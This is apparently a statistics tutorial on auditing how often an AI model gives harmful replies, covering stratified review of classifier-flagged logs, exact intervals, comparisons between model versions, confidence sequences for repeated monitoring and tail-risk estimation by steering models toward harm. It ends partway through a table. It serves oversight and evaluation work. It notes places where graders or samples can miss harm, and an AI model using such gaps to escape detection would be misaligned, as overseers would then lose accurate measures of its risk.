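Reviewers read carefully but slowly, and with a random sample of a log they would spend almost all of their time on harmless conversations. They therefore often start with conversations that a lightweight classifier, a keyword filter or a user report has flagged as suspicious. Meta's *Prevalence* describes a similar practice for estimating how many views on Facebook and Instagram go to content that breaks the rules. If violations are more common in Groups than in Feed, Meta samples views in Groups at a higher rate. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling by risk score made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, with the same number of labels.

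Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 conversations and a classifier flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers read all 2,000 and find 60 harmful. They also read 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find none. (A flag here only sends a conversation to review. The reviewers decide what is harmful, and their labels are assumed to be correct.)

Pooling the two groups gives 60 harmful conversations in 12,000, or 500 per 100,000, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from about 380 to 640. Pooling is wrong here because the formula is valid only if every conversation had the same chance of selection, and flagged conversations make up 17% of the sample but only 0.2% of the log. If the reviewers had read 20,000 unflagged conversations and again found no harmful ones, the pooled rate would have dropped to 273 per 100,000, even though the log was the same.

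### Weighting each group by its size

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the log into groups (strata) before anyone reads it, and draws a separate random sample from each. If group h holds N_h items and the reviewers find k_h harmful ones among the n_h they read, the estimated total is

Σ N_h · k_h / n_h, summing over groups

The inverse-probability estimate generalises this to any selection chances. Each harmful item found counts as 1/π, where π is its chance of selection. An item with π = 0.01 enters one sample in a hundred on average and counts as 100 when it does, so its average contribution is one. This reasoning fails for items with no chance of selection. If the reviewers read only flagged conversations, no formula gives a useful upper limit on harm in the other 998,000.

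Here each flagged conversation counts once and each reviewed unflagged one counts as 99.8. The estimated total is 60 harmful conversations, or 6 per 100,000. The flagged group has no sampling error because the reviewers read all of it. For the unflagged group, the exact upper limit for zero events is 3.69, and multiplying by 99.8 gives about 368 harmful conversations. The total therefore lies between 60 and about 428, or 6 to 43 per 100,000. The pooled interval lies entirely above this range.

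If the reviewers had found one harmful conversation among the 10,000 in the unflagged sample, the estimate would have risen from 60 to 160. The exact limits for one event are 0.025 and 5.57, so the interval for the total would have run from 63 to 616. Because one label can nearly triple the estimate, a second reviewer should check any harmful label in this sample.

### Which extra reviews narrow the interval

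Once reviewers have read every flagged conversation, only reviewing a random sample of the unflagged ones can lower the upper limit. The table assumes that every conversation in that sample is harmless.

| Unflagged conversations read | Upper limit for the unflagged group | Interval for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 368 | 60 to 428 |
| 20,000 | 184 | 60 to 244 |
| 50,000 | 74 | 60 to 134 |
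| 100,000 | 37 | 60 to 97 |

If reviewers also read the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged conversations and find no harm, the upper limit stays at about 428. Around 100 of the original random reviews fall in this group, which leaves 9,900 for the remaining 988,000 conversations, so each review still represents 99.8 conversations. Finding harm in the suspicious conversations can raise the lower limit.

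Oversampling doesn't improve the upper limit much. If the log's only harmful conversations are the 60 flagged ones, a simple random sample of 12,000 would give an average upper limit of about 416 per million, close to the 428 above. But 49% of such samples would contain no harmful conversations, and their lower limit would be 0 instead of 60 per million.

Jerzy Neyman's allocation rule minimises the variance of the estimated total by making the number of reviews in each group proportional to N_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)), where N_h is the group's size and p_h is its rate of harmful conversations. If there are 100 harmful conversations among the unflagged, the rule assigns about 400 of 12,000 reviews to the 2,000 flagged conversations. If there is one, the rule assigns all 2,000 flagged conversations for review. The best split therefore depends on the rate among unflagged conversations, which is the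 rate the auditor knows least about.

### Sampling by a continuous risk score

Dobi and colleagues draw each item with probability proportional to its views times (s^γ + ε), rather than sampling from fixed groups. Here s is a risk score from a classifier, γ sets how strongly the score affects the probability, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. They then weight each labelled item by the inverse of its draw probability.

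In a test on 300,000 synthetic items, 0.5% of them violating, with 10,000 labels per sample, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but at γ = 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. When γ is high, violating items with middling scores rarely enter the sample, and each one that does carries a very large weight.

To monitor this, Pinterest reports Kish's effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is an item's weight. This fell to 8% of the number of labels at γ = 2 and about 1% at γ = 4. However, when the researchers made the classifier much worse at separating violating items from others, the effective sample size hardly changed, but the interval widened by 63% because the sample contained fewer violations. The estimate's bias stayed below 0.3%, so a poor score mostly reduces precision, provided that the weights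 use the true selection chances.

### Combining groups when one has no events

The normal approximation adds up the estimated variances of the groups. A group with no events in its sample has an estimated variance of zero, so in the example the 95% interval is the single point 60. If the unflagged group held 100 harmful conversations, 37% of random samples of 10,000 would contain none of them. The auditor would then report 60 with no uncertainty when the total was 160. Pinterest's intervals use this approximation. Dobi and colleagues also resample the day's items to allow for uneven weights, but that doesn't help when a group's sample has no events.

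Exact limits avoid the problem. If the auditor wants the harmful total in this log, the flagged group's count of 60 is known, so only the unflagged group needs limits and the whole 5% error can go to it. To estimate the system's underlying rate, the auditor needs limits for both groups, because the 60 is also subject to chance. The simplest solution is to compute limits for each group at a higher confidence level and add them. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, an online chapter with worked code, attributes this method to Wright. With two independent groups, each needs a confidence level of √0.95, or about 97.5%. The limits are then 44 to 80 events per million conversations for the flagged group and 0 to 436 for the unflagged group, which add up to 44 to 516. This combined interval has at least 95% coverage, even when one group has zero events.

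Adding the groups' upper limits gives a needlessly high total when there are many groups. If the auditor split the unflagged conversations into ten equal topics and read 1,000 from each without finding harm, the upper limits would add up to about 5,970, compared with 368 for the undivided group. The chapter describes two better methods, which test a proposed total against every way of dividing it among the groups. One combines the groups' p-values by Fisher's method and gives about 1,700 here. The other, by Wendell and Schmee, uses the weighted estimate and gives 368, the same as for the undivided group. In general, this second method requires searching a huge number of divisions, which the chapter describes as infeasible beyond about three groups, but the search is unnecessary here because the sampling fractions are equal and no harm was found.

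Jaworski and Zieliński (2019), in *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions*, average over the possible divisions of harm between the two groups instead of taking the worst. Coverage is therefore guaranteed only on average, and not for a log where nearly all the harm is in one group. Without added randomisation, the coverage of their shortest interval can also fall below the stated level.

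An effective count can correct for unequal weights as it does for clustering. It equals y²/v, where y is the weighted estimate and v is the sum of squared weights over the events found. With one harmful conversation found among the unflagged, the effective count is 160²/10,020, or about 2.5, so the 61 harmful conversations provide only as much information about the total as 2.5 equally weighted ones. With none found among the unflagged, however, the formula gives 60 and an interval from 46 to 77, which again leaves out the unflagged group.

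Health statisticians have the same problem with age-adjusted death rates, which weight deaths by age group. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, recommend the Fay–Feuer method when coverage matters most. This method calculates the upper limit as if one more event had occurred in the group with the largest weight, which raises the limit from 77 to 407 in the example. In their simulations with sparse county data, only Fay–Feuer always kept at least 95% coverage, but the claim that it does so in general is still a conjecture.

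Other limits work for any variable with known bounds, such as a severity score between 0 and 1. *Sequential stratified inference for the mean* (2024) cites work by Hoeffding and by Maurer and Pontil on conservative limits of this kind. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance V. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no more than

sample mean + √(2V · ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

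With no events, V is zero but the last term remains. For δ = 0.025, that term is about 10.2 events, so the upper limit for the total is 1,080. Hoeffding's bound, which ignores the variance, gives about 13,600. These bounds are useful for severity scores or item-by-item weights, but they are needlessly wide for yes-or-no labels in a few groups.

| Method | None harmful among the unflagged | One harmful | Guarantee when a group has zero events |
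|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful total in this log** | | | |
| Exact limits | 60 to 428 | 63 to 616 | At least 95% |
| Normal approximation | 60 to 60 | −36 to 355 | None |
| Empirical Bernstein | 60 to 1,080 | 61 to 1,476 | At least 95% |
| **Underlying rate per million** | | | |
| Exact limits, split error | 44 to 516 | 45 to 715 | At least 95% |
| Effective count | 46 to 77 | 27 to 507 | None |
| Fay–Feuer | 46 to 407 | 27 to 601 | Conjectured |

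For two or three groups, adding their exact limits is the safest choice, and the proven coverage guarantee is worth the modest extra width over Fay–Feuer. An auditor who can't produce a useful estimate can publish only an upper limit, as Meta does for very rare violations.

### Estimating harm by generating new outputs

Stratified sampling reweights conversations that took place, while other methods have the model generate new replies to estimate how likely harm was. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) motivates these methods by noting that testing on a fixed distribution of prompts preserves how common each behaviour is but measures rare behaviours imprecisely.

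Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that one given prompt produces a harmful reply. They first make an unsafe variant of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that shifts it towards harmful replies. They sample replies x from this variant and correct for the change by importance sampling:

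estimate = (1/n) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of the whole reply under the original and unsafe models. This is another inverse-probability estimate, applied to replies instead of logged conversations. In the paper's benchmarks, it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

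The estimate is unbiased if the unsafe variant can produce every reply the original can, but to be reliable in practice, the variant must also produce each kind of harmful reply often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the original gives one kind of harmful reply with probability 2 in a million and another with probability 20 in a million, and the variant gives the first kind half the time but the second no more often than the original does. In 98% of runs with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about 2 in a million, although the true rate is 22 in a million. The estimate still looks precise because the sample contains hundreds of harmful replies. In the other 2% of runs, the estimate is about 45 times too high or more.

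Logit interpolation makes the harm more common by mixing two versions of a model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from a base model M and a version N that developers fine-tuned to fail less often. For each next token they use

log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) − a normalising constant

The fine-tuned model corresponds to α = −1 and the base model to α = 0, and larger values reverse the fine-tuning further. An earlier method measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to estimate the target rate. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate both the rate and the slope from one batch, because they can use each failing reply's token probabilities to calculate how quickly that reply becomes more likely as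 α rises.

In one test, a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned to write secure code typically produced no failures in 2,000 direct samples. At α = 4.5, 1,024 samples contained 124 failures. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate fell within a factor of three of an independent direct measurement. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation for short expressions that could fail in only one way, but it was sometimes far off for longer functions that could fail in several. Extrapolation can also be wrong, because the logarithm of the failure rate may not follow a straight line between the measured point and the target.

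Both methods need access to model probabilities, and steering also needs the weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs no unsafe variant because it samples only from the original model. During generation, it shifts sampling towards partial replies that look more likely to become harmful.

For the 10,000 harmless unflagged conversations, the auditor could use such methods to check whether the model had been close to giving harmful replies. An average probability of 1 in a million per conversation would suggest about one harmful reply among the 998,000, far below the exact limit of 368. But even knowing these 10,000 probabilities exactly would not lower that limit without further assumptions, because harmful replies could still come from rare prompts, absent from the sample, that nearly always produce them. Wording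 alone can greatly change the probability. Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion for one harmful request to Microsoft's Phi-4, and 1.5 in a thousand for a paraphrase.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add an assumption about those unseen prompts. They estimate each query's probability p of producing the behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in samples, suggests that at high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the risk of the worst query in a much larger set.

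When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and they left uncertainty estimates to future work. Their forecasts therefore have no coverage guarantee, and a prompt type unlike any of the ten riskiest queries could make the extrapolation wrong.

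An auditor can use these estimates as risk scores and keep the exact guarantee. Reviewers read every conversation with a high score and use a random sample of the rest to calculate the upper limit. If the estimates are wrong, reviewers find less harm in the high-scoring group and the lower limit is weaker, but the interval is still valid.

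## Comparing two rates and checking the logs repeatedly

An auditor who has measured one model's rate of harmful replies often wants to know whether its successor's rate is higher. Suppose the current model gave 2 harmful replies in a random sample of 200,000 turns, and the new model gave 9 in another 200,000. The estimated rates are 1.0 and 4.5 per 100,000.

### Why overlapping intervals prove little

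The exact intervals for the two rates run from 0.12 to 3.6 and from 2.1 to 8.5 per 100,000. They overlap, but the models may still differ. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists inferring no difference from overlap among common misreadings of confidence intervals. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, an article on household health surveys, explains that 95% intervals that don't overlap do imply a difference at the 5% level.

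Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference because it adds the two margins of error. If both estimates have standard error s, their intervals separate only when the estimates differ by more than 1.96s + 1.96s = 3.92s. But the standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is √2 · s, so a 5% test needs a gap of only 2.77s. When the rates are equal, the intervals separate in about 0.6% of comparisons instead of 5%. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found in simulations that checking the overlap of 84% intervals closely approximates a 5% test. The same algebra gives this result when the standard errors are similar.

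With 2 events for the current model, the exact test described below detects a difference once the new model has 10 events, but the exact 95% intervals overlap until it has 14. Checking whether the new estimate lies outside the old interval has the opposite problem, because it finds differences too often. The new estimate of 4.5 lies outside the old interval, but about one in six repeat estimates would too if the rate had not changed.

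### The exact interval for a ratio

An exact comparison starts from the total number of events. Let the two samples have N₁ and N₂ items, true rates p₁ and p₂, and expected counts μ₁ = N₁p₁ and μ₂ = N₂p₂. The counts K₁ and K₂ are independent and approximately Poisson, so their total is Poisson with mean μ₁ + μ₂. Dividing the joint probability of the two counts by the probability of their total n gives

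P(K₂ = k₂ | K₁ + K₂ = n) = C(n, k₂) · π^k₂ · (1 − π)^k₁, where π = μ₂/(μ₁ + μ₂)

Given the total, the new model's share of the events is therefore binomial. The overall level of harm has dropped out, and π depends only on the ratio of the rates and the sample sizes:

p₂/p₁ = (N₁/N₂) · π/(1 − π)

Substituting the Clopper-Pearson limits for π into this formula gives limits for the ratio. Their coverage is at least 95% for every possible total, so it is also at least 95% overall. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, trace the test to Przyborowski and Wilenski in 1940 and the interval to Chapman in 1952.

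In the example, 9 of 11 events came from the new model. The limits for its share of the events are 0.482 and 0.977. Because the two samples are equally large, the limits for the ratio of the rates are 0.482/0.518 = 0.93 and 0.977/0.023 = 43. The estimated ratio is 4.5, but the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower rate for the new model to a rate 43 times as high. If the rates were equal, 6.5% of samples with 11 events would split at least this unevenly.

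The interval depends on the sample sizes only through their ratio, so 2 and 9 events in 20 million turns each would give the same interval. If the current model had no events and the new one had 9, the interval would run from 2.0 to infinity.

The same calculation applies to OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model drew 34 serious flags and its predecessor drew 73. The ratio is 0.47, with an exact interval from about 0.30 to 0.71. This calculation treats the two counts as independent, although both models completed the same 54,218 tasks. A paired analysis would require the number of tasks that produced a flag for both models.

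A grader that catches the same share of harmful replies from both models leaves the ratio unchanged, because its sensitivity cancels. False flags, however, distort the ratio. If each sample in the example contained one, the correct counts would be 1 and 8, and the ratio would be 8 instead of 4.5. Unequal sensitivity also distorts the ratio. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* simulated trials whose diagnostic test missed more cases among vaccinated people, and the exact interval made the vaccine look better than it was. Similarly, if a new model's harmful replies are of an unfamiliar kind, the grader could miss more of them and make the model appear safer than it is.

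### Mid-P, Wald and differences of rates

The mid-P version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which narrows the ratio's interval to 1.07 to 31. A Wald interval for the logarithm of the ratio is easy to compute by hand. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, give a version that adds half an event to each count, which for equal samples is

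(k₂ + ½)/(k₁ + ½) · exp(±1.96 · √(1/(k₁ + ½) + 1/(k₂ + ½)))

The difference between the rates says how many extra harmful replies users receive, which a ratio does not. Its Wald interval is

k₂/N₂ − k₁/N₁ ± 1.96 · √(k₁/N₁² + k₂/N₂²)

For 2 and 9 events the difference is 7 events, and its standard error is √11 = 3.3.

| Method | 95% interval | Excludes equal rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, ratio | 0.93 to 43 | No |
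| Mid-P, ratio | 1.07 to 31 | Yes |
| Log-Wald with ½ added, ratio | 0.94 to 15 | No |
| Wald, difference per 100,000 | 0.25 to 6.75 | Yes |
| Hybrid, difference per 100,000 | 0.33 to 7.3 | Yes |

An auditor who chose the method after seeing the counts could report either conclusion.

Li and colleagues proposed the hybrid interval, and Krishnamoorthy and Lee (2012) tested it in *New approximate confidence intervals for the difference between two Poisson means*. It uses the Jeffreys limits l and u for each rate. The lower limit is the estimated difference p̂₂ − p̂₁ minus √((p̂₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − p̂₁)²), and the upper limit is the same difference plus √((u₂ − p̂₂)² + (p̂₁ − l₁)²). Unlike the Wald interval, it allows for a longer upper tail at small counts.

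Krishnamoorthy and Lee calculated how often such intervals contain the true difference. With expected counts of 0.5 and 0.75, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 71% of the time, because both samples have no events 29% of the time and the interval then shrinks to zero. The hybrid interval had 99% coverage at the same expected counts. Once both expected counts reached 2, coverage was close to 95% for both methods if the samples were the same size.

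The Wald interval does worse when the samples differ in size. With equal rates but one sample ten times as large as the other, and expected counts of 10 and 1, its coverage was 63.5%. *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (2026) calls the Wald interval for two proportions "systematically but erratically too narrow", but found that it can also cover too often, with 98.8% coverage for two samples of 20 and true rates of 5%.

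*Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* calculated the coverage of intervals for the ratio of two rates. It used fixed totals and set one group's rate between zero and half the other's.

| Method | 10 events in total: average / lowest coverage | 60 events in total: average / lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 98.6% / 96.3% | 96.9% / 95.1% |
| Mid-P | 97.1% / 92.7% | 95.5% / 92.4% |
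| Log-Wald | 96.8% / 87.0% | 95.7% / 88.7% |
| Jeffreys | 95.4% / 86.8% | 95.0% / 88.3% |

At 10 events, the typical mid-P interval was 12% narrower than the exact one. The case for mid-P is stronger than the table shows, because the total in an audit varies from sample to sample. Cousins and colleagues averaged coverage over that variation and found that mid-P did very well, because shortfalls at some totals offset excesses at others. They still recommend Clopper-Pearson limits to anyone who needs guaranteed coverage at every total. Those limits suit an auditor who might publicly accuse a company of releasing a worse model, while mid-P is reasonable for internal tracking.

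Likelihood-ratio intervals contain every rate ratio under which the data are not too much less probable than under the best-fitting ratio. In simulations by Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021, *Best estimator for bivariate Poisson regression*), the error rate of these intervals stayed below 1.5 times the nominal rate when both expected counts exceeded 1, even with 10 events expected in one group and 1 in the other. For unbalanced groups, Wald intervals and score intervals (which are built like Wilson's) were substantially biased even with 20 or more events in each group.

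Small counts give little information about whether a rate has changed, whichever formula is used. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson computed the sample sizes that give a one-sided 5% test an 80% chance of detecting an increase. The exact test requires expected counts of 7 and 21 to detect a tripled rate, and 20 and 40 to detect a doubled rate. An auditor would therefore have to read 2 million turns from each model to detect a rise from 1 to 2 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns.

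Their E-test does not condition on the total number of events. It estimates a common rate from the pooled data, then computes the probability of a standardised difference at least as large as the observed one. For 2 and 6 events it gives a p-value of 0.17, compared with 0.29 from the exact test, and its false-positive rate exceeded the nominal level only slightly. But when testing for any increase, it reduces the required expected counts only modestly. Expected counts of 6 and 18 are enough to detect a tripled rate, while detecting a doubled rate still takes 20 and 40, the same as with the exact test.

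### Twenty categories at once

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. If each category has its own interval with exactly 95% coverage, on average one of the 20 intervals will miss the true rate. If the categories are independent, the chance that at least one misses is 64%. Exact intervals miss less often when counts are small, but an auditor who picks the most alarming of 20 comparisons will still often find a difference due to chance.

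The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the intervals, as Williams and colleagues did when they set their threshold for undiscovered failures. With 20 categories, each interval has a confidence level of 99.75%. For 3 events in 200,000 turns, the exact interval widens by 54%, from 0.31–4.38 to 0.10–6.39 per 100,000. For a category with no events, the upper limit rises from 3.7 events to 6.7.

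The correction also makes it harder to detect a difference between two models. For 2 and 9 events, the corrected interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to about 206. If the current model has 2 events, the new one needs 15 instead of 10 before the exact test detects a difference.

Approximate methods are riskier at such strict levels because the approximation must be accurate in the far tails of the distribution. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical methods on detecting differentially expressed genes for RNA-seq data*, compared tests at a level of 0.1%, since geneticists test thousands of genes at once. With 10 events expected in each sample, the log-Wald test gave false positives in 0.41% of runs, four times the nominal level, and the exact test in 0.04%. When 25 events were expected in the second sample, the log-Wald test detected the difference in 32% of runs and the exact test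 in 19%. They recommend the log-Wald test for its power, but part of that power comes from exceeding the permitted false positive rate.

Whether the intervals need a correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A team responsible for one category can use the ordinary 95% interval for that category. A claim that no category exceeds its limit, or that the new model is worse in the category with the largest increase, depends on all 20 intervals and needs the correction. An auditor can keep the corrected intervals narrower by naming two or three priority categories before seeing the data.

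Sorting categories by how much they changed raises a similar problem. Williams and colleagues report forecast performance separately for categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. If two equally large samples each have an expected count of 3 and the true rate has not moved, the estimated rates, computed with their added half events, still differ by at least that factor 59% of the time. With an expected count of 100, they do so about 0.4% of the time. For the rarest categories, a change by a factor of 1.5 is therefore weak evidence that the true rate moved.

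### What happens when someone checks every day

A 95% interval's stated coverage applies when the sample size does not depend on the results. An auditor who recomputes the interval every day and acts on the first alarming one has many chances to be wrong.

Suppose a company has promised to stay at or below 1.5 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, and its true rate is exactly 1.5. An auditor reads 20,000 random turns a day for ten days and accuses the company of breaking its promise if the whole Clopper-Pearson interval lies above 1.5. If the auditor computes the interval once, at the end, a false accusation requires 8 or more harmful replies in the sample, which has a probability of 1.2%. If the auditor recomputes the interval each evening and makes the accusation as soon as the rule is met, the probability rises to 5.3%. Checking after every turn raises it to 9.5%, partly because a single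 harmful reply among the first 1,700 turns is then enough for an accusation, and the chance of seeing one that early is 2.5%.

The longer monitoring continues, the more likely a repeatedly recomputed interval is to miss the true rate at some point. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, simulated yes-or-no data with true rates of 50%, 70% and 90% and recomputed a likelihood-ratio interval as the sample grew from 100 to 4,000. The 95% interval missed the true rate at least once in 41% to 43% of runs. In 12% of runs, two of the intervals did not overlap, so an analyst who published both would have contradicted themselves. Raising the confidence level to 99.5% cut the share of runs with a miss to about 7%, but no fixed level keeps that share low if monitoring continues indefinitely.

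If the auditor commits to a small number of looks, a Bonferroni correction also works. For ten looks, each interval has a confidence level of 99.5%, and 3 events in 200,000 turns give an interval of 0.13 to 5.9 per 100,000 turns.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that they all contain the true rate. The auditor can therefore check the logs as often as they like, stop for any reason and still rely on the current interval.

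Pace and Salvan describe a construction from the statistician Herbert Robbins. Before seeing any data, the auditor chooses a weight function w, a probability distribution that spreads positive weight over all possible rates. After N items with k harmful ones, a candidate rate p stays in the interval if

p^k (1 − p)^(N − k) ≥ 0.05 · ∫ u^k (1 − u)^(N − k) w(u) du

The left side is the probability of the observed sequence of labels if the rate is p. The integral is the average probability of the same sequence over all rates, weighted by w. The interval excludes p once this average is more than 20 times the probability under p.

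To prove this, suppose p is the true rate and we stop the first time the average reaches 20 times the probability under p. Every sequence of labels that leads to a stop is then at most one twentieth as probable under p as under the average. The probabilities of all such sequences sum to at most 1 under the average, so they sum to at most 1/20 under p. The interval therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true rate, however long monitoring lasts. The bound is an instance of Ville's inequality, which *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) applies to any measurement between 0 and 1, such as a severity score.

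A Beta distribution is a convenient weight for yes-or-no data, because the integral then has a closed form. The guarantee holds for any choice made beforehand, but the width depends on it heavily when harm is rare. The Jeffreys choice, Beta(½, ½), puts little weight on rates near 1 per 100,000. Beta(1, b) with b = 100,000 has a mean of about 1 per 100,000, and for rare events the condition on the expected count λ = Np becomes

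λ^k e^(−λ) ≥ 0.05 · k! · b · N^k / (N + b)^(k + 1)

The table gives the resulting intervals per 100,000 turns.

| Data | Clopper-Pearson, one look | Sequence, Beta(1, 100,000) | Sequence, Beta(½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 200,000 | 0 to 1.84 | 0 to 2.05 | 0 to 4.84 |
| 3 in 200,000 | 0.31 to 4.38 | 0.17 to 5.30 | 0.02 to 8.83 |
| 30 in 2,000,000 | 1.01 to 2.14 | 0.80 to 2.53 | 0.57 to 3.12 |

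For 3 events, the confidence sequence with a well-chosen weight is 26% wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval, but narrower than the Bonferroni interval for ten looks, even though it allows any number of looks. For 30 events, it is 53% wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval. The gap keeps growing because the sequence must remain valid at all future looks. *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (2021) points out that Clopper-Pearson intervals are eventually narrower because they aren't valid at all times simultaneously.

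In the monitoring example, the sequence needs 12 harmful replies in 200,000 turns to show that the rate exceeds 1.5 per 100,000, while a single Clopper-Pearson interval needs 8. If the true rate were three times the promised one, 200,000 turns would contain at least 8 harmful replies 68% of the time, but at least 12 only 20% of the time. The fixed-sample interval is therefore better for an auditor who will look just once. The sequence is wider, but it is the better choice when alarms can go off on any day or when nobody has decided how long to keep reading. If only increases matter, *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives a one-sided version, which restricts the Beta weight to one side of the rate under test.

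The same construction can monitor two models. If the auditor reads both logs at the same pace, each harmful reply comes from the new model with probability p₂/(p₁ + p₂), regardless of what came before. Whether each harmful reply came from the new model is yes-or-no data, so a confidence sequence for the new model's share of harmful replies converts into one for the ratio p₂/p₁. With uniform weight on the share, 2 harmful replies from the old model and 9 from the new one give an interval for the ratio of 0.64 to about 109, compared with 0.93 to 43 for an exact interval computed only once.

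If the rate is constant, the auditor can also keep only the rates that have been in every interval so far, without losing the 95% guarantee. Pace and Salvan object that this running intersection may end up empty. An empty intersection is useful for monitoring because it suggests that the rate has changed. A constant rate produces one in at most 5% of logs.

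## Applying a measured rate to a new model or a later month

Auditors can use a confidence sequence to detect that a rate has changed, but they often have to predict the rate for next month or after a model update. The March log had 3 harmful turns in 200,000, which gives an exact interval of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000 for the system and traffic that produced that log. April's sample will have its own chance error, which a prediction interval accounts for. The true rate may also change, and auditors can't calculate by how much from March's count.

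### The interval for a later count

If the true rate stays the same and the auditor reads N₁ turns in March and N₂ in April, April's count is binomial given the total for both months, as in the exact comparison of two models. Each event falls in April with probability N₂/(N₁ + N₂). R Documentation's *Prediction Interval for a Poisson Distribution* credits Nelson (1970) with using this result to forecast the later count. The resulting prediction interval contains every April count that the exact test would not find significantly different from March's.

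With 200,000 turns in each month, the probability that a given harmful turn falls in April is one half. If April had 11 harmful turns, the two months would total 14, and the chance of 11 or more falling in April is 2.9%. This is above the 2.5% cutoff, so the interval includes 11. For 12 out of 15 the chance is 1.8%, so the interval excludes 12. It includes 0, because the chance that all three events fall in March is 12.5%. The 95% prediction interval is 0 to 11 harmful turns, or 0 to 5.5 per 100,000. If the rate is constant and the turns are independent, the interval contains April's count at least 95% of the time.

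| Events now | Exact confidence interval | Prediction for an equal later sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 5 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0 to 11 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3 to 22 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 16 to 48 |

At 30 events, the prediction interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the confidence interval because both samples vary by chance, which doubles the variance and multiplies the standard deviation by √2. A larger later sample adds less error. If the auditor reads 700,000 turns in April, the prediction interval is 1 to 33 events, or 0.14 to 4.7 per 100,000 turns, which is close to the confidence interval.

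This Python function finds the limits by testing each later count:

```python
from scipy.stats import binom

def predict(k, N1, N2, level=0.95):
    a, share = (1 - level) / 2, N2 / (N1 + N2)
    top = int(10 * (k + 10) * max(1, N2 / N1))
    keep = [y for y in range(top)
            if binom.cdf(y, k + y, share) > a
            and binom.sf(y - 1, k + y, share) > a]
    return min(keep), max(keep)

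print(predict(3, 200_000, 200_000), predict(3, 200_000, 700_000))
```

The simplest normal approximation for a prediction interval is as unreliable as the Wald interval. After a month with 3 events, it predicts −1.8 to 7.8 events for the next month, and after a month with none, it predicts exactly zero. Wang calls the performance of existing prediction intervals for binomial counts unsatisfactory when the true proportion is near 0 or 1, as it always is for rare harms.

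### How well OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast new models' rates by having the models rewrite replies in older models' ChatGPT conversations. Across 60 pairs of a category and a model, they found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and measured rates. Most forecasts fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the measured rate, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before seeing the outcomes, 15 of the 20 categories came within a factor of 2 and 19 within a factor of 5.

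The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some categories are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

The main preregistered test compared the simulation with this assumption of no change. It used a log score, which penalises a forecast rate q according to how improbable it made the K flags later observed in N turns:

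score = −[K · ln q + (N − K) · ln(1 − q)] / N

A lower score is better. The simulation scored better than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its mean score was slightly worse (one-sided p = 0.66), so the test did not support the claim that simulation is better.

The table shows rates per 100,000 turns for seven categories. The last column is the simulation's score minus the no-change score, in millionths, so a positive number means the simulation did worse.

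| Category | Simulation | No change | Measured | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +996 |
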